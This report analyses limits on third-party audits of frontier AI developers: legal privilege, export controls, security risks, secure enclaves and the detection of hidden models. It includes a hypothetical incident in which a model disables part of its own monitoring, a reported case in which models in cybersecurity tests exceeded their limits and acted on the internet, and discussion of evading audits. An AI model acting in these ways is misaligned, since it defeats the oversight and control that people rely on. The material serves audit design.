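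A developer that shows legal advice to an auditor normally loses attorney-client privilege over it, even if the auditor promises secrecy. A contract clause stating that disclosure waives nothing does not normally prevent this, because a plaintiff or attorney general who later demands the advice never agreed to the clause. English courts, however, generally accept that a client can share advice in confidence for a limited purpose without losing privilege against everyone else.

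The main American decisions on auditors come from companies' disputes with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a work-product privilege for accountants. As Sentelle recounts, the Court contrasted a lawyer's loyalty to the client with an independent auditor's "public responsibility" to creditors, shareholders and investors. An auditor of AI safety would have no obvious claim to stronger protection, so a developer should assume that a court could order the auditor to hand over its own notes and analysis.

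*United States v. Textron* (2009) concerned Textron's own papers estimating the tax it might owe if the IRS challenged its returns. According to Faegre Drinker's *The DC Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte*, the case depended on whether the papers were protected as work product, because showing documents to accountants waives attorney-client privilege. The appeals court in Boston held that the papers were not work product. They served only to support Textron's accounts and the audit of those accounts, and the court saw no evidence that they would have helped Textron in a lawsuit.

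Dow Chemical did better in the *Deloitte* case a year later. Dow was litigating against the IRS over the tax treatment of two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, had insisted on seeing two documents before giving a clean opinion on Dow's accounts: a 1998 memo and flow chart by a Dow accountant and an in-house lawyer, and a 2005 tax opinion by outside lawyers. The government accepted that both were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection by showing them to Deloitte.

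The court disagreed. Deloitte could not be Dow's opponent in a tax dispute with the IRS, and its professional code forbade it to disclose a client's confidential information without consent. The court also recognised that an auditor can, in practice, force a company to disclose information to it by refusing a clean opinion. It reasoned that if companies lost their protection this way, they might avoid seeking legal advice or being candid with their auditors.

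A third document was Deloitte's own note of a 1993 meeting with Dow and its lawyers about possible litigation. The court held that an auditor's note can contain a lawyer's protected thoughts, but that this one might also contain facts and other analysis that Dow could not keep secret. It told the lower court to read the note privately and decide whether the government could have part of it.

Hani (2011), in *Work Product Protection for Tax Accrual Workpapers*, welcomed the decision as reviving hope for taxpayers after *Textron*. But the decision did not overrule *Textron*, and Mondaq (2010) suggested that a company might find it easier to protect tax documents in Washington than in Boston or Houston. The appeals court that covers Houston protects a document only if litigation was the main reason for creating it. Most federal appeals courts, including those that cover California and Illinois,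 apply a more lenient test and protect a document if the company prepared it because of expected litigation.

Even that would not settle a case that the Illinois attorney general brought in state court. Illinois's work-product protection is narrower and covers only material that reveals a lawyer's theories, mental impressions or litigation plans.

### Writing a contract that preserves work-product protection

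Dow had good reason to expect secrecy because Deloitte was bound by a professional code. A safety researcher who is not an accountant may have no such code, so the engagement contract has to provide the same assurance. Sentelle cites earlier cases in which it was not enough to promise to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" or to give notice before releasing it. An exception for valid subpoenas did not undermine Dow's expectation of secrecy, because Deloitte could refuse to produce the documents while Dow defended them in court.

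This creates a problem for auditors that want the right to report to officials. If the attorney general might sue the developer over an incident, showing documents to an auditor that can send her everything it has seen looks like a way of passing them to an adversary. To deal with this, the contract can let the auditor report facts and its own conclusions but not a lawyer's litigation analysis. The government raised a similar objection in Dow's case, because auditors must sometimes report illegal acts. The court replied that an auditor can do its duty without revealing everything it has read.

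It also matters who hired the auditor. The *Deloitte* decision distinguishes an earlier case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost protection for documents it had shown to the US Defense Department's audit agency. The department was the most likely opponent in any dispute over those documents. A developer would run a similar risk if it showed its lawyers' analysis of an incident to an auditor working for a customer harmed by it.

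### A lawyer's memo about an incident

An audit might cover the Illinois duty to report critical safety incidents. According to Cooley, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, an automatic alert suggests that an internal model has switched off part of its own monitoring. An engineer confirms this by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a company lawyer writes a memo advising that the developer need not report the incident. The developer never reports it, and the auditor asks for the memo.

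The memo is legal advice, so the developer would probably waive attorney-client privilege by giving it to the auditor. Work-product protection may not apply either. Under a test that Sentelle quotes, the developer would have to show that it would not have prepared the memo in substantially similar form without the prospect of litigation. But it had to decide whether to report the incident even if it expected no lawsuit, so a court might treat the memo as routine compliance work, like Textron's papers.

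The developer would have a much stronger claim to protection for a later memo assessing its chances in a threatened lawsuit. It could show that memo with less risk to an auditor who had firmly promised to keep it secret, though the auditor would have less use for it.

To check compliance, the auditor does not need the lawyer's memo. Privilege protects what the client told the lawyer and what the lawyer advised, but not the facts they discussed, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The auditor can therefore ask for:

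- the alert and the time it appeared;
- the engineer's test records and the incident log;
- messages in which staff described the incident to each other;
- the record of who decided not to report it, without the legal reasoning.

In an interview, the auditor can ask the engineer what she knew by Tuesday afternoon, but not what she told the lawyer. The 72-hour reporting period ended at 9 a.m. on Thursday if Monday's alert was enough for a reasonable belief, or at 3 p.m. on Friday if the belief became reasonable only when she confirmed the fault. The developer missed both deadlines, so the remaining question is whether the law required a report at all, and the auditor can take its own legal advice on that.

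Without the memo, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer followed honest but mistaken advice or ignored a warning, which could matter to a regulator deciding on a penalty. If managers say their lawyers approved the decision, the auditor should report this only as a representation. A developer that wants credit for following legal advice has to be willing to disclose that advice.

### Keeping privilege claims honest

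A developer can easily claim privilege for too much. Copying a lawyer on an engineer's incident report does not make the report privileged, and neither does writing "privileged" at the top. The contract should require a log of every document the developer withholds on this ground. Dow kept such a log, which described each document's subject and why Dow claimed protection. An auditor would also want the date, author and recipients. A term such as this one could supplement paragraph 5 of the illustrative clause:

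> The Developer shall record the facts of each incident separately from any legal advice about it and give the Auditor that record. It shall list each document it withholds as privileged, with its date, author, recipients, general subject and the protection claimed. It shall not withhold a document merely because a lawyer received it.

A developer may waive privilege if it shows a disputed document to the private expert who settles disputes under the illustrative clause. A judge can read the document privately without destroying the privilege, but the expert would have to decide from the log and sworn descriptions, or leave the question to a court.

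Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in their audits before the Illinois requirement begins. If a law firm hires technical experts to help it advise a developer, the experts' work may be privileged. This can be a good way to find problems privately before an audit, but it is a poor substitute for one, because the developer would risk waiving the privilege by publishing the results.

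The FTC's 2020 order against Facebook lets the company withhold a relevant document from its assessor only by claiming privilege, so it cannot withhold one because it is a trade secret. But the claim need only be reasonable, not correct, and the assessor cannot read the document to check.

Several other FTC orders forbid the assessor to withhold its documents from the agency on grounds of privilege. A company under such an order can keep legal advice from the assessor, but once it hands the advice over, it should expect the FTC to be able to get it.

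### Export controls

US export controls can apply to an audit inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign nationals for this purpose. If the developer needs a licence and doesn't have one, it must not disclose the technology, even if its contract with the auditor requires it to.

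Model weights currently have no dedicated export classification. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced one, known as 4E091, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the removed provisions. A developer that cites 4E091 to deny an auditor access to its weights is relying on a repealed rule.

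The government can still impose a licence requirement on a single company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a government letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and disabled the models for everyone.

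On 26 June a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees, a list of named organisations and those organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June. The withdrawal expressly covered deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

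An auditor with 21 days to test Fable from 12 June would have lost 18 of them. A British researcher on the auditor's team might have regained access to Mythos four days earlier, but only if her employer was on the list.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review likewise distinguishes people who send prompts to a model from employees who work directly with its weights and probably do receive technology. If that is right, letting an auditor query a model carries much less legal risk than giving the auditor a copy of the weights. Running tests that use the weights on the developer's own machines, without revealing them to the auditor, should also be safer. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the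 letter in court, but a cautious developer would obey such a letter until a judge struck it down.

The contract can prepare for export controls. The auditor can tell the developer its team members' nationalities in advance, and the developer can undertake to identify controlled material and apply promptly for any licences. The contract should extend the deadline if the government takes time to decide. The auditor should not recruit only American citizens to avoid the problem, because US law restricts hiring on the basis of citizenship unless another legal requirement demands it.

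### Classified information

A developer that works for the military or intelligence services may hold classified information. To see it, an auditor generally needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement with the government, and a need to know the information for official purposes. The developer cannot grant any of these. The contract can require the audit firm to use cleared staff where the government agrees. It can also require the developer to tell the auditor, where the law allows, that it has excluded a classified project, so that the auditor can report the exclusion to readers.

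A developer's own research is not classified merely because it is dangerous. Apart from special rules for nuclear weapons data, the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A developer that wants to withhold its own dangerous findings usually has to rely on the security exception in its engagement contract, not on a legal ban.

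Developers sometimes restrict access to findings for security reasons. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Their statement does not mention auditors, and nothing indicates that either company refused an auditor access.

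An auditor could check much about how a company handled such a finding without learning how to exploit it. Suppose a framework required staff to restrict access to any dangerous discovery within 24 hours and to inform the board. The auditor would need to know when the discovery was made, but could read that in a supervised room, compare it with the access list and the message to the board, and report only whether the company met the deadline.

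The companies also said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. To verify this, an auditor would need a cryptographer to examine the mathematics. A developer could reasonably restrict access to one vetted expert, since every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If the developer gave no one access, the auditor could report on how it had handled the finding, but not on how serious the finding was.

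### One auditor for several rivals

Few organisations can audit frontier developers, so the same auditor may work for several competitors. METR, for example, has had access to internal information at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Competition law does not stop a developer from telling its auditor about prices, launch dates or plans for new models, but the auditor might pass this information on to a rival. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can both apply when rivals exchange such information through an intermediary.

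The intermediary can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped manufacturers of plastic additives run cartels. AC-Treuhand had knowingly assisted them, so the ruling does not make an auditor liable if it keeps its clients' secrets. The main contractual protection is again the ban on using information outside the audit. For the most commercially sensitive material, the auditor can also use separate teams.

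These terms should still let the auditor see everything it needs, but they limit what it can publish about the industry. If it reported the average unpublished test score of two developers as 50, the one that scored 40 could work out that its rival had scored 60. The auditor could wait until both models were public or include enough developers to hide individual scores. Developers should also decide separately whether to accept a particular auditor, because an agreement among rivals to exclude one could break competition law.

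### Are developers too cautious?

A developer has good reasons to consult its lawyers before showing its files to an auditor. It cannot make a leaked secret confidential again, and it may be unable to restore a privilege it has waived. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings could serve as evidence in lawsuits. Employees also have reason to be cautious, since one who releases a file by mistake is more likely to get into trouble than one who withholds too much.

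Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. The comparison is a good answer to a developer that claims it cannot show its secrets to any outsider. It is weaker on publication, because potential buyers do not normally publish what they learn. This difference justifies negotiating what the auditor may publish, but does not justify withholding evidence from the auditor.

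It is not known how often developers exaggerate their legal duties, because most of their contracts and refusals are confidential. The best-documented recent case of withholding does not show them doing so. Anthropic gave a competitive reason, not a legal one, for redacting METR's evidence, and METR had already seen the redacted material.

An auditor can test a legal objection by asking which law or agreement the developer is relying on, who could permit disclosure, and whether the developer has asked them. The auditor should also ask whether the developer has already shown the document to an investor, an insurer or another outsider. If so, the developer will struggle to argue that no outsider may see the document, and may already have lost any attorney-client privilege over it.

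## What practical limits remain once access is granted?

Even when the law permits disclosure and the developer agrees, an auditor still has to work safely, finish in time and understand what it receives. The developer's security concerns usually determine how the auditor works. An auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights, reveal how the developer trained it, or lose control of a model whose safeguards the developer has switched off for testing.

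### What deeper access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) catalogued these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and outside evaluators, and Google supported the project.

They identify seven risks. An outsider could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, get around its safeguards, or expose information by accident. Criminals could also steal an evaluator's login details, or an evaluator's account could stay open after the work ends, and either would make the other five risks more likely.

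The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of its ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
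| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

The paper describes its ratings as indicative. It rates permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access overall. It rates queries among the least dangerous, but a thief could still use a model's answers to train a copy.

The ratings cover models, data and computer systems, but not minutes, approval records or interviews, which a compliance auditor often needs most. Those records can also contain secrets, but a developer can't justify withholding them by citing the risk that model weights will be stolen.

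Most of the real incidents that Hurel and her co-authors cite did not involve audits. The closest case began in February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and no contract could have made the weights secret again.

Many of the taskforce's proposed safeguards are standard in computer security, such as accounts that expire automatically and hardware keys for logging in. The taskforce also wants evaluators to pass a security assessment before getting access. Other proposals would restrict the audit itself. For example, a developer that reviews an evaluator's query patterns to detect copying also learns what the evaluator is testing. As with activity logs, the contract can limit that knowledge to the developer's security team.

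### Outside tests that reached the internet

In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of two outside cybersecurity tests and acted on the public internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one of the tests, had deliberately allowed internet access. Irregular, the testing company that ran the other, had meant to block it but misconfigured its test environment. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an Anthropic model was responsible for most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, and the institute found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

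AISI's testers must now justify internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block a model's actions during a test. Irregular paused its evaluations and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolating, monitoring and stopping tests.

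Auditors should therefore expect to agree on these conditions before testing begins. But tighter conditions can make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker could download tools. An auditor who blocks such downloads may underestimate what a model could do. One compromise is to allow only the sites the test requires. The audit report should state whichever restriction was used.

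### Working on the developer's premises and devices

The simplest protection is for the auditor to read documents in a supervised room at the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use such rooms. The auditor can still read complete originals and compare them, for instance to check whether a test result predates an approval.

However, the auditor's specialists elsewhere cannot look at the documents, and the auditor has no copy to consult when an interviewee later contradicts one. The security protocols that Illinois permits might allow a ban on notes, which would make these problems worse. The developer could reduce them by keeping a sealed set of everything the auditor read, which the auditor could reopen if someone disputed its report.

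An auditor using a laptop that the developer issues and monitors can search and sort records as well as read them. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that give access only to the information an evaluator's role requires. The auditor can't use its own software unless the developer installs it. It also can't easily tell whether a search covers every relevant record, because the developer decides which folders the account can access. The auditor can test this by searching for something it already knows exists, such as a message that an interviewee described.

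For the most sensitive files, Brundage and colleagues suggest a "clean team", an arrangement borrowed from company takeovers. A few people see the files and are kept out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that together they can cover everything without any one of them seeing it all. But one team might confirm that a model passed its safety test and another that the board approved a release, and both could be right even though the board approved a different version from the one that passed. To catch such a mismatch, the teams need to share at least version numbers and dates.

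Brundage and colleagues also propose AI-generated summaries of material that is too sensitive to share. A summary could leave out a sentence that reveals a breach, so the auditor would want to compare a few randomly chosen summaries with the originals.

### Secure enclaves

Developers are especially reluctant to share weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a developer may even need to keep them from some of its own staff. A secure enclave could let an auditor test a model without receiving its weights. It is a protected area of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A test would work as follows:

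1. The developer and auditor agree on the software that the enclave will run.
2. The enclave produces a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key derived from the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and fingerprint, then sends its secret material in encrypted form. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends its test questions.
4. Both sides approve the test program. The enclave runs it, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

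The auditor can still ask its own questions and read the answers. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train later models on them. But the auditor can run only programs that the developer has approved, which gives it less freedom to explore.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, with staff from Anthropic and AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

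The pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest creating and approving the test. At that pace, an auditor that revised its program twenty times would need about nine hours of joint meetings.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot did not achieve the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that did involve real secrets. AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions. AVERI's questions came from a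 reserve set that no model had ever processed.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, describes the trial's compromises. Ideally, the auditor would inspect the developer's code, and the enclave would restrict any hidden parts to approved functions that can't send data out. But Gemini needed some of Google's private code, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running. The trial therefore reduced the need to trust Google but did not remove it.

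Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off. If the developer is the host, it could stop a test that was going badly, so the auditor or a third party would be a better host.

These trials needed only the model's answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain also recorded the internal activity of GLM-5.1, a public model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the supplier of the enclave service, report that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. Ordinary use of a model in an enclave is typically only 5% to 7% slower. Recording internal activity requires many more exchanges between the main processor and the graphics chips, and encryption slows each exchange.

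Recordings of a model's internal activity could also help someone copy the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system that gives evaluators analytical measurements but not the weights, and controls how much data leaves the enclave. A strict limit on that data would protect the developer but could prevent an auditor from following up an unexpected result.

Enclaves can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages. Eight were serious and could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections.

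Even a sound enclave shows only which software ran inside it, so the auditor still has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry, where users could check that their system is the one that passed. Running tests on its prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor.

### Cryptographic proofs

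A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a model or its data without revealing either. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to specific weights or data. It then runs an agreed calculation and produces a proof that the result came from the committed material. The auditor checks this proof mathematically.

An auditor could use this method to confirm that a particular model achieved a certain test score, or that a training set contains no exact copy of a hospital's records. The auditor could not browse the data, and each new question would need a new proof. A search for exact copies would miss slightly reworded records. If the developer trained the model on a file that it left out of the commitment, the proof could be mathematically valid but misleading.

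Charnock and colleagues think these proofs need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably for large calculations. For now, they suit narrow questions better than a whole audit.

### Time, computing power and cost

Evaluators often get only days or weeks of access before a model's release, and some get none until afterwards. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule, according to Charnock and colleagues.

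Security arrangements also take up some of the evaluation period. If vetting takes five days and approving the test code takes three, a 20-day evaluation has 12 days left for testing. The parties can do much of this work before the model is ready. In the 2024 pilot, for example, a researcher used mock versions of the model and dataset to write the test program without seeing the real ones.

A compliance audit depends less on the release date, because minutes and logs should still exist after release. But an auditor can repeat a safety test months later only if the developer has kept the version it originally tested.

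The auditor also needs computing power, often on chips the developer would rather use for customers or training. Ten days of testing would take more than 13 days in an enclave at the slowdown McCann-Sayles and Verma report. The Gemini trial used a machine with a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to link enclaves across many machines. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between chips could then leak information about the model.

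Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They expect automation to reduce these costs, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

A leading developer can easily afford an AAL-2 audit. But the audit would cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois, so the fine alone gives a developer little financial reason to pay for one. An assessor that refuses developers' money has to raise a similar amount elsewhere.

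### Too many records

An auditor with full access can easily receive more than it can read. If 40 employees each write 50 messages a day for 230 working days, they produce 460,000 messages a year. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 32 working weeks to read them all.

Software can do the first sort. AISI used automated scanning alongside expert reading to review the 122 test runs in its investigation. An auditor still has to check what the software discards. If it discards 450,000 messages and the auditor reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are relevant, but that could still be 4,500 messages. The auditor might do better to read everything from the few days around each release. If security rules permit only the developer's own AI model for sorting, the auditor would be relying on a product it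 is auditing.

The auditor often needs the developer's engineers to explain which database holds the release decisions, or to extract the records. An engineer could omit some records by mistake or on purpose. KPMG faced a similar problem with Wirecard's payment records. To guard against omissions, an auditor can watch the engineer run the search, keep a copy of the exact instructions, and compare the number of results with a count from another source.

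Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation. This should speed up answers, but it also gives that person influence over what the auditor sees, so the auditor should be able to approach other staff directly.

Auditors need several kinds of expertise themselves. Hurel and colleagues observe that AI evaluators understand how models behave, while cybersecurity professionals have decades of experience in managing access, and recommend that the two groups work together more. Using enclaves takes further expertise, because someone has to verify the digital fingerprints. Participants in the 2024 pilot wanted a check as simple as looking for the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. Without one, an auditor that lacks the expertise has to trust someone else to verify the fingerprints.

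### When the system changes after the audit

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They suggest reviewing governance and security once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring to track anything that changes faster.

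They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards might hold only for a named version with a named filter. The conditions need to allow minor changes, since a report that lapsed with every software update would almost never be valid. New weights or a weaker filter should make the finding lapse, but a faster server probably should not. The auditor also needs a way to learn of changes, such as a weekly check of the model's digital fingerprint. That check would reveal new weights but not new instructions to the same model.

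Findings about past compliance last longer. If the developer followed its release procedure in March, that remains true whatever it changes in April.

### Finding what nobody mentioned

An auditor can't request a record or model that it doesn't know exists. Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to detect omissions, mainly for audits at the highest assurance levels.

Auditors can compare what the developer's chips could have done with what the developer says they did. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the Illinois threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 8% of the chips' annual capacity. If the developer can account for 95% of that capacity, the remaining 5% is too little for a hidden run of that size, but enough for one of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining an existing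 model to remove its safeguards could take far too little computing power for auditors to notice.

The accounts could also be false. A developer might record a secret training run as customer use, or rent chips from another company and leave them out. The auditor can look for such gaps by checking electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices. Brundage and colleagues consider these accounts technically difficult and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about computing use largely on trust.

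The auditor can also pick jobs at random from the log of work on the developer's chips and ask which model each job involved. If an undisclosed model accounts for 2% of the jobs, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it accounts for only 0.1%, the chance is about 14%. The log is harder to edit selectively than a list managers prepare for the auditor, because computers record the jobs automatically. Someone could still delete entries, so Brundage and colleagues want tamper-evident logs at the highest level, which would reveal the deletion.

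In interviews, the auditor can ask people from different teams which models they used last month and compare their answers with the developer's register of models. Open questions work better than asking staff to confirm the register, because an employee may mention a model without realising that it is missing from the register. However, few people may know about a secret project, and those who do may be afraid to talk.

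All these checks could miss a small team that works on rented chips outside the company's accounts and logs. The auditor's best chance of discovering this work may then be for a team member to come forward. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for such reports and rewards for people who reveal withheld information. Rewards may encourage false claims, so the auditor should treat a report as a lead, not proof.

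A lead from an employee can still make the right of access useful, because an auditor that knows a model exists can demand the records under its contract. The auditor should word the request so that the developer can't identify the employee, for example by asking for records of every model trained that year, not just the one she named.
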